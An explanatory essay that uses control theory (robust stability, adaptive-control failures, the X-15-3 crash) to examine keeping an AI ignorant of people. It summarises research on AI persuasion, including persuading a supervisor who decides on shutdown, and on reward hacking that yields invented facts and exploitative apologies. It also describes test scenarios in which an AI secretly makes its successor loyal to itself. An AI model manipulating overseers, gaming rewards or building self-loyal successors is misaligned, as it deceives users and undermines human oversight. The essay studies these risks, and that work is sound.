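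On average, personal information increased the change in opinion by 0.43 percentage points, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence had a much larger effect, 2.29 points above that of a plain instruction to be persuasive. Some approaches with a stronger basis in psychology, such as reframing an argument to fit the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

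*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also found that the volume of information mattered most. It compared newer models with elite debaters, including four world champions. Neither the AI nor the debaters knew the people they were trying to persuade. The AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and it wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with their 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Most of the effect wore off, falling from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

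Political persuasion hardly requires a detailed model of the listener, if that means a file on the individual. But these experiments do not show that an AI with no knowledge of people could persuade anyone. All the models were trained on huge amounts of human writing. A behaviorist genie would lack most of the general knowledge this provides, and none of the experiments included such a system. Even without a file, the models could also respond to what the listener wrote. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that difference may come from adapting to the listener, and some from having time to make more arguments.

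Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 14,779 people, in which chatbots asked participants to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Concentrating on facts about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures, adding 16.2 points. Letting the model choose among several strategies during the conversation produced the most signatures, adding 23.7 points.

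Hackenburg and colleagues warn that earlier comparisons, including those between personalised and generic messages, may therefore be misleading about behaviour. This weakens the evidence about the case that worries AI safety researchers most, in which a supervisor decides whether to shut down an AI. That decision is an action, and the supervisor has often worked with the AI for months before making it. The AI may by then know far more about the supervisor than nine facts from a questionnaire, so a small effect on strangers' political opinions is weak evidence of what it could do with that knowledge.

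### Removing and adding text about AI

A designer might also exclude what people have written about AI. Language models are trained on novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI, and they may learn from these how an AI is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on different texts about AI. They built the baseline on the unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues' work on dual-use biology.

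For another model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI by discarding about 9 per cent of the main training data. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents described AIs behaving badly, and the other's described AIs behaving well. The researchers then gave every model thousands of imagined situations, each with a safe and an unsafe action. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

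| Training text | Unsafe choices in situations like those in the added documents | Unsafe choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Keeping the AI ignorant helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the good examples alone. The stories about bad AIs seem to have made the unsafe action more likely by suggesting what an AI would do. The AI did not need the stories to choose that action, since the question described both options. A model of a supervisor's weaknesses causes harm in a different way. Designers can counteract a bad example with better ones, but they cannot make a supervisor's weaknesses harmless by telling the AI more about them.

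Further training in safe and helpful behaviour reduced these differences but did not remove them. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the unsafe choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on extra stories about bad AIs was then safer than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise bad behaviour clearly enough for the later training to remove it. The added training text lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points.

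Random guessing would produce 50 per cent unsafe choices, so the ordinary model was close to chance before the further training. Tice and colleagues also tested a small model by having it choose between two actions, and a capable agent that has to work out its own steps in a long task may behave differently.

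## When a fixed controller meets something outside its model

People who argue for keeping an AI ignorant assume that its mistakes will do less harm than the missing knowledge would have done. Control engineers can test part of this assumption for a fixed controller before they switch it on, if they have the controller's rule, a model of the system it controls, and a limit on how wrong that model could be.

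A plant from Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, makes a convenient example. The designer's model is 2/(s + 1), which is shorthand for dy/dt = 2u − y. It could describe a motor whose speed, y, settles at twice the voltage, u, within a few seconds. The real plant has an extra lag of about 0.13 seconds that the designer left out, perhaps from a sluggish power supply:

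2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The letter s stands for a rate of change. Engineers find the response to a sine wave of frequency ω by replacing s with jω, where j is the square root of −1. They measure ω in radians per second (rad/s), and 6.3 rad/s is about one cycle per second.

### The small-gain condition

Engineers write the real plant as the model multiplied by (1 + E), where E is the relative error. Here E = −(s² + 30s)/(s² + 30s + 229). The size of E is 13 per cent at 1 rad/s, so the model is nearly accurate for slow changes. It passes 100 per cent near 10.7 rad/s and peaks at about 116 per cent. When the error is above 100 per cent, the real response may have the opposite sign to the predicted one, so a correction based on the model can push the wrong way.

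The controller sets the voltage to 1.14r − 0.65y, where r is the target speed and y is the measured speed. Rohrs and colleagues write the feedback gain as k = −0.65, which is negative because the controller lowers the voltage as the measured speed rises. In the thermostat's notation, the correction strength is K = 0.65, and the model's loop gain is L = 1.3/(s + 1).

A loop oscillates by itself when its loop gain equals −1. The error changes the loop gain from L to L(1 + E), which moves it by a distance of |LE|. The distance from L to −1 is |1 + L|. If the error always moves the loop gain by less than that, the real loop can never reach −1. Dividing one distance by the other gives the small-gain condition:

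|T| × |E| < 1 at every frequency, where T = L/(1 + L)

T is the closed-loop response, the share of a change in the target that should appear in the output according to the model. The condition guarantees stability if the part left out of the model is stable by itself and the loop would be stable with the model in place of the plant.

| Frequency (rad/s) | Relative error, \|E\| | Closed-loop response, \|T\| | Product |
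|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 10.7 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 21 | 116% | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The product never rises much above 0.14, so this loop is stable by a wide margin. The calculation uses only the size of the error, not its cause. *Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty*, a page of teaching notes, defines robust stability as guaranteed stability for every deviation from the model that the designer allowed for in advance. In 1966, the mathematician George Zames suggested that "only coarse information about a system" might be enough to predict its general behaviour (quoted in Safonov and Fan, 1997, *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*).

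### How strong the correction can be

Someone who knows the real plant can calculate exactly when the loop becomes unstable. The loop's natural motions depend on the values of s that make this expression zero:

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k

With k = −0.65, the constant at the end is 527. By the Routh test, a loop described by s³ + as² + bs + c is stable exactly when a and c are positive and a × b is greater than c. Here a × b is 31 × 259 = 8,029, so the loop is stable when the constant, 229 − 458k, is between 0 and 8,029, which means k must be between about −17.0 and 0.5. The designer could make the correction 26 times as strong before the motor began to oscillate, at about 16 rad/s. The model, which has only a single lag, does not predict this limit.

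If the designer knows the exact size of the error at every frequency, the small-gain condition guarantees stability up to K = 17.02, just below the true limit of 17.03. Designers rarely know that much. If the designer knows only that the error grows by at most 13.1 percentage points per rad/s, which is true of the real plant, the condition guarantees stability only up to K = 3.8.

The theorem is right to give this lower limit, because some plants that fit the designer's information do become unstable just above 3.8. One of them briefly moves the wrong way whenever the voltage changes, and the designer has to allow for it because they can't rule it out. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call such methods conservative to the extent that some of the plants they guard against are impossible.

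A cautiously low K makes the motor worse at its job. If a constant load slows the motor, the controller leaves 1/(1 + 2K) of the lost speed uncorrected, which is 3 per cent at K = 17, 12 per cent at K = 3.8 and 43 per cent at K = 0.65. But a sensible engineer would still keep K below the stability limit. At K = 10 the real loop is stable, but the motor overshoots its target badly and each swing is about half as large as the one before.

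The loss can be much greater when the model leaves out a resonance. Dahleh and colleagues describe a motor turning a flexible beam with a weight at the end. Their simple model treats the beam as rigid, and a controller based on it should bring the beam to its target in a fraction of a second. In a fuller model that includes bending, the same controller makes the beam unstable. Near the beam's natural bending frequency, the rigid model's relative error is about 1,500 per cent, so the closed-loop response there has to stay below about 0.07.

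They then design a safe controller without adding the bending to the model. It works, but it is exactly 1,000 times as slow as the first, and the beam takes minutes to reach its target. A slowdown of about 40 times would have satisfied the small-gain condition. A designer who understood the bending well could probably do much better than that, because the controller could correct for the bending.

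### A model that is good for one controller and bad for another

The control theorist Brian Anderson uses two plants to show that nobody can judge a model without knowing which controller will use it. One is 1/(s + 1), and the other is 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)), which has an extra lag of 0.1 seconds.

When the target rises from 0 to 1 and the correction strength is 1, both outputs climb smoothly to 0.5 and never differ by more than about 0.06. An engineer who tested the simpler model only at this strength would find it excellent. At a strength of 100, the first output rises to 0.99 within about a twentieth of a second and stays there, but the second overshoots by nearly 60 per cent and swings back and forth five times a second before it settles.

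Conversely, strong control can make very different plants behave alike. After a disturbance, a plant described by dy/dt = u − y returns to zero if left alone, whereas one described by dy/dt = u + y moves further and further from zero. With a correction strength of 100, the two respond almost identically because the correction overwhelms the difference. A model that is adequate for strong control may therefore be useless for predicting what the plant does without it.

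If an AI whose model leaves something out acts cautiously during tests, good results show that the model is adequate for cautious action. They are weak evidence of how the same model will perform once the AI has more power or searches harder for the best plan.

### Optimal controllers with no safety margin

In the 1960s and early 1970s, many control theorists hoped that optimisation would handle such problems. The favoured method was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The designer supplies a linear model, the strength of the random noise, and a cost that adds up squared errors and squared control effort. These determine the controller with the lowest expected cost. Because sensors rarely measure the whole state of the system, the controller runs a copy of the model to estimate the rest.

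Early attempts to use LQG control on realistic problems were disappointing. Safonov and Fan describe a classified study in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made it surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft also went badly, and its report recommended "common sense pragmatic techniques" for modifying designs derived from pure theory. Safonov and Fan attribute both failures to too little attention to stability margins, which measure how far the real system can differ from the model before the control loop becomes unstable.

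In 1975 P. K. Wong gave some reason for optimism about these margins by proving that if sensors measure every variable in the model, the optimal controller tolerates any increase in the strength of its actuators and a reduction of up to half. It was still unknown whether anything similar held when the controller had to estimate some of the variables. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed with a counterexample that no margins are guaranteed in that case.

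His plant has two variables, of which the controller measures one and estimates the other. The designer chooses q, the weight on errors compared with control effort, and σ, the strength of the noise. The optimal loop becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than the model assumes by more than a fraction 1/(df), where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

When q and σ are both 1, the limit is 5.6 per cent. When both are a million, an actuator one part in a million too strong makes the system unstable. No choice of weights gives this plant a tolerance above 6.25 per cent. The controller is optimal in every case, but only for the plant in the model, and it gets more fragile as the designer puts more weight on keeping errors small.

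Doyle showed that optimality alone does not guarantee robustness. Many optimal controllers work well, but engineers have to check each design. To make a controller more robust, he suggested designing the estimator as if the plant were noisier than it is. In his example, assuming much more noise at the point where the actuator acts restores nearly all of the tolerance that Wong proved. This works because the controller relies less on its model.

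### Strong planners with frozen models

An AI that plans with a frozen model compares many possible actions and picks those with the best predicted results. Some of these are good, but others only look good because the model is wrong about them, and a longer search finds more of both. The motor's controller doesn't have this problem, because the error in the motor's model is the same whichever controller the engineer chooses.

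Tian, Wen and Li (2026) demonstrate this effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. They froze published world models and had a standard planner search for sequences of actions. In each round the planner tried 300 sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted results and generated similar ones for the next round. In one task, which was to get through a door between two rooms, the planner's plan worked in 56 per cent of the problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, although the predicted results kept improving.

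Whenever Tian and colleagues could compare a working plan with a later one that failed, the model had predicted a better result for the failing plan. On this task, 52 per cent of the problems that the planner had solved at some point still ended in failure. Limiting the planner to actions of a size found in the training data lowered this to 37 per cent. Some bad plans pass this limit because they consist entirely of ordinary actions in an unusual combination.

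The losses varied widely across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. Seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent. The door task was unusually hard for the planner because some position labels in its training data were wrong. In these tests, the system also carried out each plan without checking the results along the way. Feedback would catch some of the mistakes, as it does for a thermostat with a poor model.

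Tian and colleagues also found a partial fix that leaves the model frozen. A small second network infers which actions would have produced the predicted states, and the planner avoids plans whose actions do not match the inferred ones. This raised success on the door task from 39 to 76 per cent. The check requires a second source of knowledge about how actions change the world, which a designer may not want to supply for the part they have excluded.

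The more usual repair is to let the model learn from its failures. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner trained with a frozen model exploited an error in which the model predicted that a robot arm would pick up a cube even when the arm missed it. A better search could not fix this, because the error was in the model. The researchers ran the planner, collected its failures and retrained both the model and the planner on them. On a harder set of problems, success rose from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with one kind of model and from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with another. An AI with a frozen model of people could not correct its errors about them this way.

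### A safe planning horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such errors are almost unavoidable. It defines an exploitable model as one that ranks some policy, or way of acting, above another that is actually better. If an AI can choose freely from a continuous range of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable, apart from trivial cases and models that happen to rank all policies correctly. Restricting the AI to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

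A second theorem is more useful to a designer because it concerns the size of the mistake. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the model never misplaces more than a fraction δ of the probability when it predicts the next state. The designer can tolerate wrong rankings as long as the two policies do not differ by more than ε both in the model and in reality. The AI can then safely plan over a horizon of up to

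H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

steps. With ε = 1 and an error of 1 per cent, the horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times as accurate extends it only to 101.

This resembles the small-gain condition. In both, the designer starts with a limit on the model's error and calculates how slowly the motor must respond or how far ahead the AI may plan. The designer needs to know only how large the error can get, not what it is.

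An exclusion makes this limit very strict because the theorem uses the largest error for any state and action, however accurate the model is elsewhere. If the model puts half the probability on the wrong outcomes for a single action that affects the excluded people, the safe horizon with ε = 1 is about 2.4 steps. The actual mistakes may be far smaller, since the formula covers the worst case. But a designer who wants a guarantee for a long plan would have to keep the AI away from actions whose results depend heavily on the excluded part.

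### Frozen models of what people like

Developers have more experience with another kind of frozen model. When they train a chatbot on human ratings, they often fit a reward model to predict the ratings, freeze it, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. The reward model is a model of people, and some of its predictions are wrong.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the resulting improvement is real. They trained language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters on the scores of small, frozen reward models, and treated the scores of two larger reward models as true quality. By the end of training, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality. In one run, this share rose from 7 per cent after 50 training steps to 39 per cent after 600. Quality stopped improving at about step 370, while the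 score kept rising.

The models learned different habits depending on the reward model's particular errors. Neither reward model could check facts, but one gave higher scores to confident detail. In 97 to 100 per cent of tests, models trained on it invented details about laws, towns and studies that do not exist, up from 83 to 95 per cent before this training. The other reward model gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent. Models trained on that one invented much less, but they left 67 to 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

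Quality levelled off in these runs and did not collapse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty that keeps a model close to its behaviour before the training. The penalty works much like a low correction strength in a control loop, since it stops the system from moving far into regions where the reward model is unreliable. When they weakened the penalty in one exploratory run, quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. This loss is small and comes from a single run, and quality was measured by a learned model that may have its own errors.

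*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model learned to exploit this, apologising so persistently that the training collapsed.

Updating the reward model helps a great deal. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one model to write short stories and another to plan research experiments, with a stronger language model standing in for a human expert. When a fixed, weaker judge set the rewards, the expert's ratings began to fall within a few hundred steps. Even at its best, this training achieved only 8 per cent of the possible improvement for stories and 39 per cent for research plans. Regularly retraining the judge on the expert's comments about the latest work raised these figures to about 80 per cent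 for stories and 100 per cent for research plans, with far fewer expert ratings than direct training would need.

This result is awkward for a designer who wants to keep an AI ignorant of people. The frozen judge failed because it stayed the same while the model's writing changed, and the fix was a steady supply of new information about what the expert thought.

### What the guarantee requires

The main advantage of a fixed controller is that engineers can calculate in advance where it will fail. For the motor, they can state the limit, 17 times the measured speed, before turning it on. The limit holds as long as the plant stays within the assumed error. Adaptive controllers lose this advantage. Rohrs and colleagues chose their plant to show what can happen when a controller adapts to it.

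The calculation is only as reliable as the limit on the error, and people can make that error very large. Suppose the office AI's restricted model represents staff as heaters that never open windows. In reality, for every 2 degrees the heating adds, they open enough windows to remove 3. The room then gets 1 degree colder when the AI expects it to get 2 degrees warmer, an error of 150 per cent. For slow changes, the small-gain condition allows a loop gain of up to 2. Above that, the AI responds to a cold room with more heat, the staff open more windows, and the room gets colder still.

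When the loop gain is below 2, the loop is stable but still does harm. At a loop gain of 1, a draught that would have cooled the room by 1 degree cools it by 2, so the staff would be better off without the controller. This linear calculation leaves out that real staff would close the windows when they got too cold. The example still shows that a guarantee of stability is weaker than the safety argument needs, because a stable system can make people worse off indefinitely.

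To set the right limit, the designer has to know how the staff react to heat, even though the AI does not. This is possible in an office, where someone can watch the windows for a winter. It is much harder for an AI that advises millions of people or takes actions nobody has tried, since measurements from ordinary conditions may not cover the unusual plans a strong planner finds. If the staff change their habits, the old limit becomes wrong. A cautious designer therefore leaves a wide margin and accepts that the AI will act more slowly and plan less far ahead than its model of the building alone would allow.

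## When an adaptive controller meets something outside its model

An engineer who does not know how strongly to correct the motor's speed could have the controller adjust its own correction strength, K. This works if the motor matches the designer's model, 2/(s + 1). The real motor has an extra lag, and a fixed K is safe only up to about 17. Rohrs and colleagues showed that a tiny but lasting disturbance can cause an adaptive controller to raise K from a safe value of 0.65 past this limit, making the motor unstable.

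The voltage still follows the fixed controller's rule, u = Fr − Ky, but K and F, the weight on the target, can now change. F starts at 1.14. The designer describes the desired behaviour with a reference model, dyₘ/dt = 3(r − yₘ), which covers 95 per cent of the distance to a new target in one second. The error, e = y − yₘ, is how much faster the motor runs than the reference model. Two equations adjust the gains:

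dK/dt = y × e

dF/dt = −r × e

When the speed and the target are positive and the motor runs too fast, K rises and F falls, and both changes lower the voltage. Each gain changes in proportion to the error times the signal it multiplies, because a gain that multiplies a large signal has a large effect on the voltage.

If the designer's model were exact, K = 1 and F = 1.5 would make the motor behave just like the reference model. To prove that the controller is stable in that case, one measures how far it is from perfect behaviour:

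V = ½e² + (K − 1)² + (F − 1.5)²

In the derivative of V, the terms containing the unknown gain errors cancel, leaving dV/dt = −3e². V therefore never grows, so the gains stay within a fixed distance of their ideal values. The error goes to zero for any bounded target.

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved similar results for many adaptive controllers. All the proofs assumed, in effect, that the controlled plant never delays a sine wave by more than 90 degrees. A plant with a single lag meets this condition, but the real motor delays fast waves by up to 270 degrees.

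### Small errors that add up

The controller multiplies the error by a signal, here the speed, and adds up the product over time to get the gain K. It then multiplies K by the signal to get the voltage. Suppose the speed contains a wave c sin ωt and the error contains a wave a sin ωt. Their product is ½ac(1 − cos 2ωt), which averages ½ac, so K grows by that much per second for as long as the waves last. If a and c are both 0.5, K rises by 0.125 per second, or 7.5 per minute.

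Rohrs and colleagues prove that this chain of operations has infinite gain, meaning that the ratio of its output to its input has no upper bound. The small-gain condition guaranteed the stability of the fixed controller, but it can't do so here because it requires the product of the gains around the loop to be less than 1.

The motor can become unstable in two ways, one of which depends on phase. At 16.1 rad/s, the motor with its starting gains returns a wave half a cycle late, so the correction reinforces the wave. The wave and the gains grow steadily until the loop amplifies the wave on each pass, and then they grow explosively. This can happen while K is still well inside the range that is safe for a fixed controller.

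The other route, parameter drift, can occur at any frequency, including zero. An error that adaptation cannot remove keeps pushing K in one direction until K leaves the safe range. A disturbance at the output has this effect because it appears in both the measured speed and the error, so their product contains the square of the disturbance, which is never negative.

Rohrs and colleagues simulated both routes on the same motor, starting each time from the same safe gains:

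| Target | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Oscillation and gains grow steadily, then explosively |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | Stable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable by the phase route |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Speed settles into a steady oscillation while K drifts until the motor is unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Speed settles with a constant error while K drifts until the motor is unstable |

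At 8 rad/s, the controlled motor delays a wave by only 133 degrees, so a target that varies at this frequency does no harm. A disturbance at the same frequency still causes a drift that makes the control loop unstable. None of the adaptive controllers that Rohrs and colleagues analysed could stop this drift at any frequency they tried.

With the constant disturbance, the target is zero, so the error equals the measured speed, 3/(1 + 2K). K rises at a rate equal to the square of the error and reaches 17 after about 13 minutes, while the error shrinks from 1.3 to less than 0.1. Someone who watched only the error would think the controller was improving until it failed. A fixed controller with K = 0.65 would stay stable, but its error would remain at 1.3.

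The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. With a disturbance of 0.3 the motor would run for 22 hours, and with 0.03 it would run for about three months, so a week of testing would find nothing wrong. The drift also does not have to go as far to cause instability if the unmodelled dynamics are worse. When Rohrs and colleagues gave the motor a more pronounced resonance, a disturbance of 0.1 at 8 rad/s made it unstable about as quickly as a disturbance of 0.5 had before.

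### The MIT rule and bursting

By then, adaptive controllers had been failing in surprising ways for two decades. In their lecture slides *Adaptive Control*, Bernhardsson and Åström call the early work on aircraft "the brave period" and summarise its method as "Develop an idea, hack a system and make flight tests". Disasters followed, and researchers developed the theory later.

One method from that time was the MIT rule, which changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. The rule works out this direction as if the parameter were constant, so it is reliable only when the parameter changes slowly compared with the plant. Take a plant with two lags, 1/(s + 1)², and a controller that multiplies the target by one adjustable gain. The reference model is the same plant with a gain of 1. The MIT rule changes the gain at a rate of −γ × yₘ × e, where γ sets the speed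 of adaptation. For a constant target R, the stability of the loop depends on

s³ + 2s² + s + γR²

By the Routh test, the loop is stable when γR² is less than 2. With γ = 1, the controller works for a target of 1 but becomes unstable for 1.5, even though the plant is the same and the model is exact. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, lists the unpredictable failure of the MIT rule among the reasons practitioners were right to distrust adaptive control.

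Another of his reasons is bursting, in which an adaptive controller may run well for perhaps a week, oscillate violently for a short time, and then run well again. This can happen to the motor. When the target stays at 2, the error is zero whenever F = K + 0.5. The gains K = 1 and F = 1.5 satisfy this equation, and so do K = 30 and F = 30.5, which would make the motor unstable. While the speed is steady, the controller has no data to distinguish the two pairs. Noise can slowly move the gains from the first pair towards the second, because there is no error to correct the drift. Once K passes 17, the motor starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides the missing data, and the adjustment can bring the gains back to safe values.

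*Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, 2011) reports a burst in a simulation run on a small unmanned aircraft's computer. The simulation included an artificial lag that the controller's model left out. The controller followed slow changes in the target turn rate well. When the target began to vary faster, the controller suddenly sent commands of up to 100 degrees per second in both directions. After 20 seconds, one of its parameters had jumped to a new value, and the aircraft followed the target again.

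Persistent excitation rules out bursting when the model is right. It requires the signals to keep varying enough to reveal every parameter. For the motor, every small change of a given size in the two gains must keep affecting the voltage. The square of the resulting voltage change, summed over any period of some fixed length, must exceed a fixed positive amount. A constant target fails this test because raising K and F by the same amount changes the voltage in proportion to r − y, which is zero once the motor reaches its target. A target that follows a single sine wave passes because the size and delay of the motor's response are two independent facts about the motor, enough to determine two gains.

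Engineers can provide excitation by adding a small test signal to the target. The price is that the motor never runs quite steadily.

### What the counterexample proves

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not "serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". Anderson described their counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all of these algorithms. Åström (1985), in *A Commentary on the C.E. Rohrs et al. Paper*, and later Anderson gave the narrower explanation that the controller in these examples learns either from signals that carry too little information or from signals at frequencies where its model is wrong.

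The constant targets are examples of poor excitation. The target at 16.1 rad/s varies a lot, but the model's relative error at that frequency is 113 per cent. The only gains that make the real motor match the reference model there are F = 0 and K = 17.03, which is exactly where the motor becomes unstable. Adaptation moves the gains toward this stability limit because those values fit the data. At 8 rad/s, the matching gains are about F = 1.3 and K = 5.1, well inside the safe range, which is consistent with the one stable run.

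On this view, an engineer should excite the plant at frequencies where the model is good and filter out other frequencies. Rohrs and colleagues had anticipated part of this answer, accepting that a designer can restrict the target but pointing out that nobody can restrict the disturbances. Filtering the plant's output did not solve the problem in their tests, and filtering the error only lowered the dangerous frequency. A rich target helps only if the disturbance is small by comparison, because it creates errors that pull the gains back when they start to drift.

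The two sides soon moved closer, and in the same year Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) published *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* together. The counterexample had shown that the old proofs did not cover real plants, and the commentary that engineers could identify the causes of the failures. A later theorem supports the original warning. According to Dobrokhodov and colleagues, Georgiou and Smith proved in 1997 that a conventional adaptive controller has no robustness margin, so an arbitrarily small difference between the plant and the model can make it unstable.

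### Repairs and what they cost

Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, finds that most repairs either limit the parameters or add damping to how they change. Both approaches give up the perfect tracking established in the original proofs. The constant disturbance of 3, which made the motor unstable after 13 minutes, is a convenient test of each repair.

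A **dead zone** switches off adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, K stops rising at 14.5, when the error has shrunk to 0.1. But a disturbance of 4 would still push K past 17, so the designer has to know how large the disturbances can get. The controller also learns nothing from small errors, including those that its own settings cause.

**Leakage** constantly pulls each gain towards zero or another value the designer trusts. If K leaks away at 10 per cent per second, it settles at 2.5 under the disturbance of 3, far from the limit. But leakage also acts when there is no disturbance, and then it pulls the gains away from the values the controller has learned. With a steady target of 2, the same leakage takes K from its ideal value of 1 to about −0.25. The speed is still almost exactly right, but the controller now feeds errors back with the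 wrong sign. If a load slowed the motor, the immediate loss of speed would be twice as great as with no feedback. One variant, the e-modification, makes the leakage proportional to the size of the error, so the gains don't leak when there is no error.

AI developers already use something similar: the penalty in Wang and colleagues' training runs works like leakage towards a trusted starting point.

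Nguyen's own repair uses a different damping term, whose strength, ν, he can calculate rather than find by trial and error. On the Rohrs motor, ν must be greater than 0.117. When adaptation is very fast, the voltage approaches (2/ν)(yₘ − y), which is the rule of a fixed controller with K = 2/ν. The minimum ν of 0.117 therefore corresponds to the earlier limit on K of about 17. Nguyen chooses ν = 0.426, which is equivalent to a K of 4.7. This is well below the limit, but it makes the motor settle about 10 per cent below its target. In this extreme case, the repair makes the controller stable by taking away most of its ability to adapt.

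**Projection** keeps the gains inside a set that the designer considers safe. The controller learns freely inside the set, but if an update would take a gain outside, it drops the part that points outwards. The set is hard to choose. An engineer who knew the real motor could let K rise almost to 17, but one who had only the rough error limit from the fixed design would have to stop at 3.8. Projection stops drift, but it may not stop the phase route, which can make the motor unstable while K is still inside the set.

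**Normalisation** divides each update by a number that grows with the size of the signals, such as 1 + y², so large signals no longer cause extreme updates. In the MIT rule example, this makes the loop stable for every target as long as γ is below 2. It does almost nothing to prevent drift, where the signals are small. The motor with the constant disturbance would last about 16 seconds longer.

**Slow adaptation** means choosing a small γ, so that the plant settles before the gains have changed much. This prevents the adjustment from interacting with the plant's oscillations. Nguyen gives an example in which a conventional controller with fast adaptation becomes unstable when the voltage arrives two milliseconds late. But slow adaptation only postpones drift. At a tenth of the speed, the motor would fail after more than two hours instead of 13 minutes. A slow controller also takes longer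 to respond to a real change in the plant.

**Safe switching** adds a supervisor that can overrule the adaptive controller without modifying it. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues, in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, divide the possible gains into a finite list of controllers. The supervisor disqualifies the controller in use if the plant's inputs and outputs have not shrunk enough after a trial period. When every controller has failed, the supervisor reinstates them all and gives each a longer trial.

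They tested this on the Rohrs motor with a target of 2 and the disturbance at 8 rad/s. Without the supervisor, the motor became unstable. With it, the system reached gains that worked after two disqualifications. The supervisor needs no model of the plant and no limit on the disturbance, but at least one controller on the list must be able to stabilise the plant. It detects a bad controller only after that controller has caused trouble. A short trial may disqualify a good controller, and a long one gives a bad controller more time to do damage. Rosa and colleagues admit that the swings before the supervisor finds a good controller may be unacceptable in practice. Such swings are tolerable in a simulated motor, but an AI whose mistakes affect people may do lasting harm during the trial.

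All of these repairs restrict learning. Normalisation and slow adaptation restrict only its speed, and they are the two that don't stop drift. To stop drift, a designer has to limit what the controller can learn, make it forget, or take away some options.

### The crash of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, NASA's X-15-3 rocket plane broke apart about 65,000 feet above sea level, and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

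NASA flew three X-15s, and only the X-15-3 had the adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. Its rule differed from the one Rohrs and colleagues studied. The designers wanted strong correction at every speed and altitude, so the MH-96 raised its gains until it detected oscillation at about half a cycle per second, the frequency at which they expected instability to begin. It then lowered the gains until the oscillation stopped. This required little advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. Pilots rated the X-15-3 as good as or better than the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry, when flying conditions changed most.

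*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reconstructs the last flight from the radio conversation between the pilot and the ground. An electrical disturbance weakened the controls at 85,000 feet on the way up. The aircraft began to drift off its heading, and at its peak of 266,000 feet it pointed 15 degrees to the right. On the way down it turned sideways to its path and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but he was now in an upside-down dive. The MH-96 began to oscillate, which prevented him from pulling out.

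Dydek and colleagues then built a computer model of the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, paused at about 15 degrees, went into a spinning dive and never recovered, because the MH-96 oscillated and could not bring the nose up. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft completed the flight nearly as well as it did with no failure.

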